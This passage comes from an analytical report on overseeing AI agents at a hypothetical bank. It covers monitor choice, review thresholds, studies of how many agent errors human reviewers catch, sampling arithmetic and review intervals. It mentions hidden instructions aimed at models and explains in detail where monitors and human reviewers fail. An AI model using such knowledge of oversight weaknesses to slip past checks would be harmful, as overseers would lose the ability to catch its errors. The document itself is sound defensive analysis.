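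A bank should therefore choose a monitor that differs from the agent. In its draft, the FSB made a similar point about benchmarking, or comparing one model's output with another's, which it considered most helpful when the second model uses different data or methods. Tarnbrook could run its monitor on another company's model and give it the raw transactions without the agent's explanation. It could also add a plain rule, such as flagging any closure where the customer sent more than £5,000 abroad that week. Such a rule is crude, but its result doesn't depend on how well the agent writes its summary.

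Different models may share some weaknesses because companies train them on much of the same text. A thief can also write hidden instructions that work on several models. The FSB suggests several layers of cyber defence, so that the others still work if one fails, and it warns that advanced AI can sometimes compromise layers such as detection. An AI monitor therefore shouldn't be the only thing between an agent and an irreversible action. People also need to check some of the work that the monitor has passed, to find out what it misses.

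The cost of AI monitoring could rise too. An opinion piece on Singapore Law Watch argues that AI companies currently sell their services for well below what they cost to run, which makes both an agent's work and the AI that verifies it look cheaper than they are. The warning is reasonable, but AI checks could become much more expensive and still cost less than human review. At 2p per check, monitoring Tarnbrook's 5,000 mismatches would cost £100 a day, or £1,000 after a tenfold price rise. Having people check them would cost £2,500 a day, assuming one minute per mismatch and £30 an hour. Ordinary rules that need no AI model would cost almost nothing in either case.

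### Where to set the thresholds

A threshold based on value is the easiest to understand. Suppose Tarnbrook's 300 daily payments consist of many small ones and a few large ones:

| A person approves | Payments reviewed a day | Share of the money reviewed | Reviewing time | Money that goes out unreviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments of £20,000 or more | 24 | 55% | 1.2 hours | £1,080,000 |
| Payments of £5,000 or more | 90 | 82.5% | 4.5 hours | £420,000 |
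| Every payment | 300 | 100% | 15 hours | None |

With the £5,000 threshold, reviewers cover more than four-fifths of the money in less than a third of the time. This is the strongest practical argument for reviewing exceptions.

But people learn where a threshold is. A dishonest supplier could split a £24,000 bill into five invoices of £4,800, and none would reach a reviewer. The software should therefore add up what each supplier receives over a week or a month and apply a threshold to the total as well.

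Thresholds for a monitoring model are harder to set, because the model gives each item a score and somebody has to decide how suspicious an item must look before a person sees it. Suppose 50 of the 5,000 daily mismatches are wrong and a reviewer spends a minute on each flag:

| Setting | Errors flagged | Correct items flagged | Reviewing time | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 45 | 990 | 17 hours | 5 |
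| Medium | 35 | 198 | 4 hours | 15 |
| Strict | 15 | 10 | 25 minutes | 35 |

On the sensitive setting, only about one flag in 23 is a real error, so reviewers will spend nearly all their time confirming that nothing is wrong. On the strict setting, most flags are real errors, but the monitor misses 70% of the errors. Managers may also mistake the strict setting's nearly empty queue for a sign that the agent is doing well.

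Tarnbrook can choose between these settings by comparing the cost of extra review with the cost of the errors it prevents. Moving from strict to medium costs about £104 a day and prevents £800 of errors, so it is worth doing. Moving from medium to sensitive takes about 13 more hours of review a day, which costs £400 at £30 an hour. It prevents ten more errors at £40 each, also £400, so the bank gains nothing. The right setting would be different for alerts, where a missed error could do far more harm and a bank might sensibly accept 20 false alarms for each real one.

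These sums depend on how many errors the monitor misses, which Tarnbrook can't tell from the flags alone. It could find out by running the monitor on old cases with known answers before it goes live. It should also send test requests through the limits, such as a £20,001 payment or a duplicate invoice, to make sure the software stops them.

The FSB's draft sensibly says that firms should preferably set performance thresholds before they see the results, because otherwise it is tempting to decide that whatever the system achieved was good enough. The thresholds should separate acceptable results from those that need investigation and those that indicate a serious problem. The FSB admits that setting them in advance may be harder for agents. It also suggests that firms define triggers for moving from one form of oversight to another. Tarnbrook might let the mismatch agent run within its limits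 while fewer than 1% of sampled entries are wrong, investigate between 1% and 3%, and return to prior approval above 3%.

A bank may not have enough reviewers to go back to approving every action in advance. The FSB's draft mentions moving a system from autonomous to human operation in stages, which is a useful alternative to a complete shutdown. The payment agent could lose its authority to release money but keep matching invoices to orders, leaving staff less to do by hand.

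### Which agents could run on limits?

The mismatch agent suits this approach best, because software can check the amounts and account numbers in its entries, and the bank can reverse the entries. Tarnbrook could let it post entries of up to £200 between listed accounts, cap the daily total, and send everything else to a person. It would still be worth checking a small random sample of the posted entries to catch errors that fall within the limits.

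Whether automatic limits save money on supplier payments depends on how often the agent makes mistakes and how many of them the automatic checks catch. Raising the approval threshold from zero to £5,000 saves 10.5 hours of review a day, worth £315, and lets 210 payments, averaging £2,000 each, go through without human review. If 1% of those payments are wrong and the bank recovers nothing, the errors cost £4,200 a day. The automatic checks would have to catch about 93% of them before the bank saved any money, assuming a human reviewer would have caught them all. If only 0.1% are wrong, the checks need to catch 25%. Tarnbrook should therefore measure the agent's error rate under full approval before it raises the threshold.

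Limits can do much less for the alert agent. Tarnbrook could stop it from closing more than 950 alerts a day, or from closing any that involve a customer on a watch list. The first limit would catch a fault that made the agent close everything, and the second would protect the most obvious cases. Neither limit would detect nine mistakes among the agent's usual 900 closures.

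## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

Most of the calculations for Tarnbrook so far have assumed that a reviewer catches every error in the work she checks, but real reviewers miss some. Their detection rate, the share of errors they notice in the items they review, matters for all three positions on frequency. If Tarnbrook's staff notice only half of the wrong payments they check, an hour of payment review prevents £800 of losses instead of £1,600, and the other half go out with a person's approval.

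### Bankers with a biased adviser

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, about half from banking and half from human resources, to test how they respond to an AI system's recommendations (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each banker chose between two loan applicants twelve times. The applicants had earlier received about €4 in a game, seen it triple, and decided how much to give back. Bankers earned more if they picked applicants who had given back more.

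A third of the participants chose alone. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Those who chose alone tended to favour women, while those who used the generic AI favoured men. The fair AI reduced the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

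But participants didn't follow either AI very closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by following the AI every time. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the problem was algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

A reviewer can do harm by overruling a correct recommendation as well as by accepting a wrong one. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) describes an experiment in which adding a human made people more willing to use an automated system but made the decisions less accurate.

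The lending experiment is a limited guide to reviewing internal agents. The bankers read six facts about each applicant, not a loan file, and the AI was a simple scoring model. The researchers measured bias in the bankers' choices, not how many errors they caught. The experiments on agents described below do count errors, but their participants were programmers, paid testers and staff of a technology company. None of these experiments shows how many errors auditors, fraud analysts or alert reviewers catch in an agent's work. Lloyds and Sardine have published how often staff agree with their agents, but the share of errors staff catch can't be calculated without knowing how many errors the agents made.

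### People checking an agent's work

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each to do with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, was wrong and failed an automatic check in two, and had a silent defect in the other two, meaning that it was wrong but passed the check. In one task with a silent defect, the code ignored refunds when adding up a customer's charges. Participants knew that the check covered only basic functions.

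Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Skilled programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%, but there were only seven skilled programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The overall rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, since participants fixed 75% of the defects in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest.

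*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues at Microsoft Research, 2026) reports a controlled experiment in which 12 employees of a large technology company checked answers from an agent that browses the web. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, with about five minutes for each. The published figures imply that the participants caught 26 of the 48 wrong answers, or 54%.

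A much larger test found a much lower catch rate. Anthropic, an AI company, makes a coding agent called Claude Code that can ask its user's permission before running a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding exercise and replaced one routine permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. An automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

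Anthropic sells the automatic check and published the result to explain why it was making the check the default. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer at work. But they knew somebody was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful.

| Experiment | Reviewers | What they checked | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One dangerous command among routine requests | 13.6% |
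| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 people with some programming skill | Code with a defect that passed the automatic check | 39% (fixed) |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | 12 technology employees | A web agent's answers, half of them wrong | 54% |

A dangerous command is the most obvious of these errors, much easier to recognise than a missing refund, but it had the lowest detection rate. The testers saw it in the middle of other work, among dozens of harmless requests, whereas participants in the Microsoft study knew that their job was to say whether an answer was right and had several minutes to do it. How an organisation sets up a review may therefore matter as much as how subtle the errors are.

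### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) also examines ordinary use of the company's agent, drawing on millions of interactions. The Decoder reports that new users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with about 750 sessions of experience. Users also interrupt the agent more as they gain experience, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% at first.

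Experienced users therefore seem to monitor the agent as it works instead of approving its actions in advance. This could be sensible if they interrupt at the right moments, or it could be complacency, and we can't tell which from the rates alone.

Data from outside the company give some reason to doubt that human reviewers catch the errors. *SWE-chat* (2026) studied real sessions with coding agents and found that users interrupted the agent 3.5% to 5.2% of the time and objected to its work after about 46% of prompts. They objected about as often when they left all the code to the agent as when they wrote some of it themselves. But code that agents wrote alone had 0.47 new security flaws per thousand lines, three times as many as code that people and agents wrote together. Users were clearly paying attention, but apparently not to security, perhaps because a security flaw doesn't stop a program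 from working.

### Why reviewers miss errors

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation leaves people to step in when a machine fails but takes away the practice they need to do it well. Later researchers found that people who supervise reliable machines become complacent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) mentions a 2020 study in which dermatologists' accuracy fell when they saw an AI's wrong answer. It also describes judges in Kentucky who changed their decisions to fit a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their old habits, so reliance on a machine does not always grow.

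Newer experiments suggest that correct outputs can build trust very quickly. Dissanayake's participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so the exact figures mean little, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive. If one success is enough to make reviewers less careful, the people who review Tarnbrook's alerts would be less careful nearly all the time, because they would see about 99 correct closures for every wrong one.

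A better AI can make human review worse. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes a recruiting study in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when both had a high-quality AI. The experienced recruiters benefited more from a lower-quality AI, presumably because it kept them attentive.

Reviewers also miss errors because errors are rare. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues asked volunteers to look for particular objects in artificial images of baggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. People who almost never find anything get used to answering "no", and they stop looking sooner.

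Attention also declines over time. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer tick round a blank dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of them after the first half hour. When Anthropic tested its agent, testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous commands appeared, so the testers who saw them late may have differed in other ways, such as working faster.

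Time pressure probably lowers detection too, though the evidence for this is less direct. Dissanayake's participants spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, but some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, found that those who considered monitoring and interruptions more demanding were also more likely to agree that they approved code they did not fully understand. A bank that cuts alert reviews from six minutes to two to save on salaries should expect its reviewers to approve work they do not fully understand.

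Explanations can persuade a reviewer that a wrong answer is right. Grunde-McLaughlin's participants often justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the agent's steps looked reasonable. The steps often were reasonable, but the agent had carried one of them out incorrectly. Practice doesn't seem to help. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* reports an experiment in which people failed to learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

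The last cause is missing context. In an early study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium in Seattle. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent estimated the youth price because it couldn't find it, and only three participants noticed. Only two noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington state, which affected the price. The log listed the agent's actions, but reviewers had to think of the residents' discount themselves.

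The banking equivalent of the residents' discount is a debt missing from a credit memo. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues more generally that reviewing only an agent's outputs can't reliably catch its errors, because AI systems make errors at rates and in patterns that such a review doesn't detect.

### Noticing an error and acting on it

A reviewer may notice an error and still let it through. Dissanayake and colleagues traced what happened in each of the 43 cases where a silent defect survived:

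| What went wrong | Cases |
|---|---|
| The participant ran only the required automatic check | 6 |
| The participant checked in a general way, for example by running the supplied example again | 23 |
| The participant tested for a plausible problem, but not the one in the code | 5 |
| The participant produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| The participant recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |

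In 39 of the 43 cases, the participant never recognised the defect. Most had done some extra checking, which partly explains their confidence. For the 23 who checked in a general way, the checks felt like review but had little chance of exposing the defect.

Reviewers who notice an error probably fail to act on it more often in a bank than in a laboratory, because rejecting an agent's work at a bank can delay a customer or annoy a manager. One participant in the aquarium study noticed that the agent wasn't using the official website but trusted it anyway, even with nothing at stake. The lending experiment is more worrying because the researchers had told participants about the generic AI's bias. In later interviews with 13 volunteers from the study, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, and asked for better guidance on when to override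 the AI.

A reviewer who doesn't notice errors needs more time, better evidence or more skill. A reviewer who notices them but approves the work anyway needs clear grounds for rejecting it and a manager who won't object. The bank can't tell from its records which failure occurred, because both leave the same approval in the log. A reviewer who merely clicks a button, which the OCC warned against, leaves that same approval too.

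### Which remedies raised the detection rate

The largest improvement among human reviewers followed feedback. Dissanayake's participants did three tasks, saw how their solutions had performed, and then did three more. They fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They did about as much extra checking in both rounds, but targeted it better in the second. One participant said learning of a failure made the later questions look like possible traps. However, every participant got feedback, so some of the gain may have come from practice.

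Bank reviewers rarely get such feedback, because nobody knows which errors they missed. A bank could provide it by planting errors. Airports do this with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, then shows screeners whether they spotted the weapons. In 2007 Wolfe and his colleagues found that short practice sessions with frequent targets and full feedback helped volunteers find rare targets afterwards. The volunteers found more because they became more willing to say they saw something, so a bank that copied the method should expect more false alarms.

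Planting five wrong closures a day among Tarnbrook's alerts would add about half an hour of daily review, at six minutes each. The software would have to keep planted closures from taking effect if a reviewer approved them. The planted errors would also have to resemble the agent's real ones, or reviewers would learn to spot the fakes.

Planting errors also lets an institution measure the detection rate, which is hard to judge in other ways. Dissanayake's participants were nearly as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed one. Typing speed, mouse movement and heart rate didn't distinguish the two cases either. Participants who fixed defects spent more of their time not typing, so a manager who judged reviewers by how busy they looked could reward the wrong people. Asking participants how thoroughly they had checked was somewhat more useful. Those who fixed one silent defect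 and missed another generally rated themselves more thorough on the one they fixed.

Another remedy is to have reviewers form a judgement before they see the agent's answer. Researchers call this kind of design a cognitive forcing function. In 2021 Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that such designs reduced people's acceptance of wrong AI advice more than simple explanations did, though people disliked the designs that worked best. The main drawback for a bank is time. If an alert took ten minutes to investigate before the bank used the agent, a reviewer who judges first will take about ten minutes again, and the bank loses most of the time the agent saved. The method makes more sense for a small sample, like the ten credit memos a week that a second person at Tarnbrook rebuilds from the borrower's documents.

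Better displays of evidence have had disappointing results. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues first tried three ways of summarising the agent's work:

- With a flowchart of the agent's steps, participants spotted 39% of wrong answers.
- With a written summary linked to screenshots, they spotted 52%.
- With a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they spotted 65%, but took about nine minutes on each wrong answer, compared with seven for the flowchart.

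Each display came with different questions, so the checklist may have had easier ones. The researchers then built an improved checklist and compared it fairly with the agent's standard log. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, which they do not consider a meaningful difference. The published figures imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the small gain came from rejecting fewer correct ones. Participants found errors faster with the checklist, in 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they missed an error, their average confidence in the wrong answer was 4.8 out of 7 with the checklist and 3.6 without it, and the checklist's row of green ticks may have reassured them. Participants saw the agent's answer with every display, so these studies don't show what would happen if a bank gave reviewers the evidence without the agent's answer.

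None of these experiments tested rotating reviewers between tasks or capping the number of items each person reviews. The decline over Anthropic's sessions is a good reason to try both. A cap alone would probably not be enough, since even testers who saw the dangerous command early let it through about 83% of the time.

Software made the biggest difference in any of the experiments. Anthropic's automatic check stopped 800 commands that testers approved. Using both would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, only six more than the check alone. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that asking people to approve every few steps doesn't keep them safe, but points out that the automatic check still misses 11%. The check also screens for destructive or irreversible commands, which are often recognisable on sight, unlike wrongly closed money-laundering alerts.

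### What applies to a bank

A bank shouldn't use the detection rates themselves in its calculations. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most experiments on overseeing AI use artificial tasks, and that researchers have only begun to study how people oversee these systems at work. A compliance officer has training, a professional reputation and possibly legal duties, which should make her more careful than a paid tester. But she does the job for years rather than an hour, and the agent will be right almost every time, which could make her less careful.

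The reasons reviewers miss errors probably do apply to banks, though not equally to every task. Tarnbrook's payment reviewers can compare the amount and account number with an invoice, and the answer is usually clear, so their detection rate could be well above 54%. Errors in alert closures and credit memos are more like the silent defects, because the reviewer has to work out what might be missing before she can look for it.

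Human oversight has worked in some settings. The Parliament Magazine article cites drivers who took over from autonomous cars in dangerous situations, and child welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's errors. A driver can see the road for herself, and a lending officer who has met the borrower and visited the business can similarly check the agent's work against what she has seen. A reviewer who knows the customer only through the agent's summary can't do this, however alert he is. Walter (2023), in a policy brief on the EU's AI Act, argues that institutions should use human overseers only where they have proved effective in the particular case. This is a demanding standard, but a bank could meet it by planting errors in the agent's work and showing that its reviewers catch them.

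### More items can mean fewer errors caught

If detection falls as the workload grows, a bank can increase the number of items it reviews and catch no more errors. Suppose nine of the alert agent's 900 daily closures are wrong and Tarnbrook has 30 hours a day to review them. The detection rates here are invented:

| Review plan | Time per closure | Wrong closures reviewed | Detection rate | Wrong closures caught |
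|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 900 closures | 2 minutes | 9 | 20% | 1.8 |
| A random 300 | 6 minutes | 3 | 50% | 1.5 |
| The 300 riskiest | 6 minutes | 6 | 50% | 3 |

Reviewing fewer closures more carefully helps here only because the bank can tell which ones are riskier. If it chose closures at random, the detection rate would have to more than triple to make up for the closures that nobody reviews. Tarnbrook could measure its own detection rates by planting the same kinds of error in two-minute and six-minute reviews for a few weeks.

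Reviewers may also catch more errors if a bank asks them to approve plans rather than individual actions. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of requests to run individual commands but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before it starts. Not all of these rejections catch errors, since people may reject a plan because they have changed their minds or dislike the approach. Still, a plan gives the reviewer a real decision to make. Tarnbrook might catch more errors by having a person approve the payment agent's list of the day's suppliers and totals, and then examine the unusual ones, than by having them click through 300 separate requests.

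Prior approval can be worthwhile even with a low detection rate if errors are expensive. On the earlier assumptions, an hour of payment review would cost £30 and prevent about £220 of losses, even at Anthropic's 13.6% detection rate. But if three payments a day are wrong, between two and three of them would still go out on average, so the bank would also need limits on what the agent can pay. Anthropic still recommends that people review its agent's high-stakes changes to live systems.

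## What sample size and review interval can detect

Tarnbrook's reviewers check 50 of the mismatch agent's 5,000 entries each day and 100 of the alert agent's lower-risk closures. Whether such small samples can reveal a problem depends on the agent's error rate, the reviewer's detection rate and the number of items she reviews.

### The chance of finding an error

Call the error rate p, the detection rate d and the number of reviewed items n. A random item contains an error that the reviewer notices with probability pd, so she finds nothing in it with probability 1 − pd. She finds nothing in n items with probability (1 − pd)^n. Her chance of finding at least one error is therefore:

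1 − (1 − pd)^n

If 1% of the items are wrong and she notices every error, a sample of 50 gives her a 39.5% chance of finding one. To be 95% sure of finding one, she needs far more:

| Error rate | Items needed if she notices every error | Items needed if she notices half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

Halving the detection rate roughly doubles the sample needed. People missed many errors in the experiments on coding and web agents, so the right-hand column is safer for planning.

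Bank examiners already use this arithmetic. The OCC's *Sampling Methodologies* (2020), a booklet for its examiners, gives the same formula without the detection rate, which in effect assumes that examiners recognise every error they read. An examiner first chooses a confidence level of at least 90% and a tolerance rate, which is the error rate she wants to show the bank does not exceed. With a tolerance of 1%, she needs 230 items for 90% confidence and 459 for 99%. She must not change either choice after picking the items, because she could then adjust the test to fit the result.

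The formula doesn't include the total number of items the agent handles. A random sample of 299 items can detect a 1% error rate about equally well whether the agent handles 5,000 items or 5 million. Another weakness of a uniform 5% rule is therefore that it gives weak evidence about tasks with few items. If Tarnbrook checked 250 mismatches and 15 payments under the rule and found no errors, it could be 95% confident that fewer than 1.2% of all mismatches were wrong, but only that fewer than about 18% of all payments were.

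Reviewers also have to choose the items at random. A reviewer who always takes the first 50 entries of the morning will never see a fault in foreign-currency accounts if the agent handles those accounts in the afternoon.

### What a clean sample shows

When a reviewer finds no errors in n items, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the 95% confidence level. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is close to −3.

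If the reviewer finds no errors in a sample of 50 mismatches, the error rate could therefore still be as high as 6%, or 300 wrong entries a day, which would cost Tarnbrook £12,000. If the reviewer notices only half of the errors, that upper limit doubles to 12%. Twenty clean days in a row, or 1,000 items, lower the limit to 0.3% if the reviewer catches every error. But the bank can combine the days only if the agent stayed the same throughout. If the supplier replaced the model on day 15, only the last few samples are evidence about the new version.

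No sample can show that an agent makes no errors. The OCC tells its examiners that they would have to test every item to rule out errors.

Finding one error in a sample of 299 items, a rate of 0.33%, does not establish that the true rate is below 1%. According to the OCC's tables, the true rate could be as high as 1.58%, and two errors would raise that limit to 2.09%.

A bank that requires a perfect score on 299 items will reject many agents that are good enough. Suppose an agent gets 0.5% of its items wrong, half the 1% that the bank will tolerate. A perfect reviewer who checks 299 items still has a 78% chance of finding at least one error, so the agent will usually fail. The OCC warns that its sample sizes are too small when examiners expect to find some errors. A test that allows one error needs 473 items, and one that allows two needs 628.

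### Errors that pile up before anyone notices

Suppose a new fault makes the alert agent decide 10 of its 1,000 daily alerts wrongly, and a reviewer checks a random 50 at the end of each day. A perfect reviewer would find the first wrong decision after 2.5 days on average, and a reviewer who notices half of the errors would take 4.5 days. The second reviewer has about a one-in-20 chance of finding nothing for 12 days, by which time the agent would have made 120 wrong decisions.

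| Share of decisions that are wrong | Average days to the first detected error: perfect reviewer | Reviewer who notices half | Wrong decisions by then: perfect reviewer | Reviewer who notices half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0 | 1.1 | 101 | 108 |
| 1% | 2.5 | 4.5 | 25 | 45 |
| 0.1% | 20.5 | 40.5 | 20 | 40 |

A rare fault takes much longer to find but causes fewer errors each day, so the number of errors before discovery is about the same. If a reviewer checks one item in 20 and catches every error in the items she checks, about 20 errors will occur, on average, before she finds one. If she catches only half of them, about 40 will occur. The numbers in the table are a little higher, and much higher for the 10% fault, because she checks only at the end of the day.

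The number of items a bank reviews determines how precisely it can estimate the error rate, while the share of items it reviews determines how many errors happen before it finds one. People who disagree about whether to review a fixed number or a fixed percentage may be trying to answer different questions.

A bank can also choose what share to check based on the harm it can bear. Tarnbrook checks one mismatch in 100, so a fault would produce about 100 wrong entries, costing £4,000, before a perfect reviewer found one, which seems acceptable. If it checked one supplier payment in 20, it could expect 20 wrong payments, worth £160,000, before the reviewer found one. To find a fault in the alert agent after about five wrong closures, it would have to check one closure in five, or two in five if the reviewer notices only half of the wrong ones.

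By this measure, Tarnbrook's schedule is weakest on credit memos. A second person rebuilds ten of the 1,000 memos each week from the borrower's documents, so about 100 bad memos would pass before a rebuild exposed one. If lending officers caught half of them by reading, the other 50 would cost £2.5 million at £50,000 each. Rebuilding 50 memos a week would cut that loss to about £500,000 and take one full-time person, which seems worth paying for.

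When a review finds one error, past work may contain others like it. The OCC asks its examiners to consider whether a bank should do a look-back, a search through past work for the same problem, when customers may have been harmed or the risk to the bank is significant. After 4.5 days of the alert fault, Tarnbrook would have 4,500 alerts to recheck, which would take 450 hours at six minutes each. It could recheck far fewer if it identified the cause and searched only for matching alerts.

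### How often to review the whole agent

Engineers have long faced a similar problem with machines whose failures nobody notices until an inspection, such as a standby generator. Kaio and Osaki (1988), in *Inspection policies*, describe the best-known model, by Barlow and colleagues, which balances the cost of inspections against the cost of leaving a failure undiscovered. A simple version needs three numbers. A full review of the agent costs c, faults arise at a rate of f a day, and each fault does harm h a day until someone finds it. The best interval between reviews, T, follows in four steps:

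1. A review every T days costs c/T a day.
2. A fault can start at any time between two reviews, so it lasts half an interval on average, as the textbook *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* explains. Each fault therefore does harm of hT/2, and faults cost fhT/2 a day.
3. The total daily cost is c/T + fhT/2. A longer interval makes the first part smaller and the second part larger, and the total is lowest when the two are equal.
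4. Setting c/T equal to fhT/2 and solving for T gives T = √(2c/(fh)).

Suppose a full review of the mismatch agent costs £2,000 and a fault arises once every 100 days, so f is 0.01. The fault makes 2% of the entries wrong, which costs £4,000 a day. T is then 10 days. If a fault in the payment agent misdirects 50 payments a day, worth £400,000 in total, and c and f stay the same, T falls to one day. The daily harm is a hundred times greater, but the interval is only ten times shorter because T depends on the square root of the harm.

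Tarnbrook's schedule can leave the full review of the mismatch agent to once a year, rather than every 10 days, because the daily sample of 50 would find a fault of that size in less than two days on average. The annual review only has to find the faults that the daily samples miss, which are usually small, so the bank should apply the formula to those. If such a fault arises once in 1,000 days and causes one wrong entry a day, at £40, T comes to 316 days.

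The estimates can be rough. In the first example, reviewing every 10 days costs £400 a day in total, half for reviews and half for faults. Reviewing every five days or every 20 would cost £500. A bank that underestimates the harm by a factor of four will choose an interval twice as long as it should and pay a quarter more than necessary.

The fault rate is the hardest of the three numbers to estimate for a new agent. By the rule of three, if thorough checks found no fault in 60 days, the rate could still be as high as 5% a day, which would shorten the 10-day interval to 4.5 days. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* also gives a method for choosing the schedule with the lowest worst-case cost when the probability of failure is unknown.

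Fault rates also change over time. Kaio and Osaki's version allows for this by making review frequency rise with the square root of the fault rate. If faults are nine times as likely in the two weeks after a model update, the bank should review the agent three times as often during those weeks.

Their paper also covers inspections that sometimes miss a fault. If a review finds only half of the faults, a fault lasts 1.5 review intervals on average instead of 0.5, and the best interval falls from 10 days to about 5.8. Less reliable reviews therefore need to be more frequent. This assumes that each review has an independent chance of finding the fault. If the reviewers don't know how to recognize a missing debt, they will overlook it every time, and the bank needs different reviewers or a different test.

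### Where the interval formula fails

The formula assumes that faults are rare, that they persist until someone finds them, that reviews always find them, and that harm grows at a constant rate. Allowing for missed faults removes only the third assumption.

The formula fails for a single irreversible loss. If an agent sends £500,000 to a thief in one payment, the loss is complete within minutes, whether the next review is tomorrow or in three months. Because the interval makes no difference to the harm, the formula gives the lowest cost when the institution never reviews at all. Institutions should still review, but such payments also need prior approval or a hard limit.

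A very short T is a similar warning. If a fault sent all of Tarnbrook's £2.4 million of daily payments to the wrong accounts, T would be about 0.4 days, and the bank would still lose an average of nearly £500,000 before the review.

Harm can also speed up. A money launderer who notices that the bank never questions a certain kind of transfer will send more of them, so the second week of a fault may be much worse than the first. The formula then gives too long an interval. It is also misleading when faults come and go, because an agent that misreads only month-end statements may pass a review held on the 12th of every month.

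### Sampling risky items more heavily

A bank can find more errors with the same number of reviews if it knows where to look. Suppose, as before, that nine of the alert agent's 900 daily closures are wrong and that six of those are among the 300 riskiest. A perfect reviewer who checks 50 closures has these chances of finding at least one error in a day:

| How the bank picks 50 closures | Chance of finding an error |
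|---|---|
| All at random | 39.5% |
| 40 from the riskiest 300, 10 from the rest | 58% |
| All from the riskiest 300 | 64% |

The agent's log can contain warning signs. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) examined how AI agents sorted 1,247 alerts about possible cyberattacks. When agents decided without retrieving any records, they dismissed real attacks at a high rate. Tarnbrook could use its agent's log to find every closure where the agent never opened the customer's transactions, at almost no cost.

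A model's uncertainty is another possible sign, though acting on it can take up a lot of reviewers' time. *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering* (2026) tested a method that labels each transaction as suspicious or legitimate and sends it to a person if it can't rule out either label. When the method had to keep the correct label about 90% of the time, it settled the large majority of transactions by itself. At 99%, one of the three models tested left 30% of transactions for people to decide. An agent can also be confidently wrong, and this method would not send those cases to a person.

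*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) goes further by using the results so far to choose what to sample next. The researchers tested this method on an AI system that extracts facts, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories of fact. The method identified the weak categories and sampled them most. "Anytime-valid" means that an auditor can check the results after every item and stop at any point without invalidating the conclusion. With an ordinary fixed sample, a manager who checks the results every evening and stops on a good day will be overconfident, because each check is another chance to see a good result by luck.

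### Why some of the sample must stay random

Taking ten of the 50 closures at random from the supposedly safe group, rather than all 50 from the riskiest group, seems worthwhile. It lowers the bank's chance of finding a familiar error by about six percentage points, but gives some protection against an unfamiliar one. Suppose a new fault makes the agent wrongly close 5% of the alerts in the safe group, or 30 a day. A reviewer who checks only the risky group will never see these errors. If she also checks ten random closures from the safe group, she has a 40% chance of finding at least one each day.

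A weighted sample also gives a misleading error rate. In one of the OCC's hypothetical examples, examiners pick 24 of 100 commercial loans to check whether the bank has classified them correctly. They take all four loans in the two riskiest groups and ten from each of the other two groups. They find that the bank misclassified all four of the riskiest loans and one of the other 20. That is an error rate of 21% in the sample, which is a poor guide to the rate in the whole portfolio. If the examiners had picked the 20 at random within their groups, they could have scaled up each group's result to its size and estimated that nine of the 100 loans were misclassified. The OCC forbids any such estimate when examiners choose the loans by judgement.

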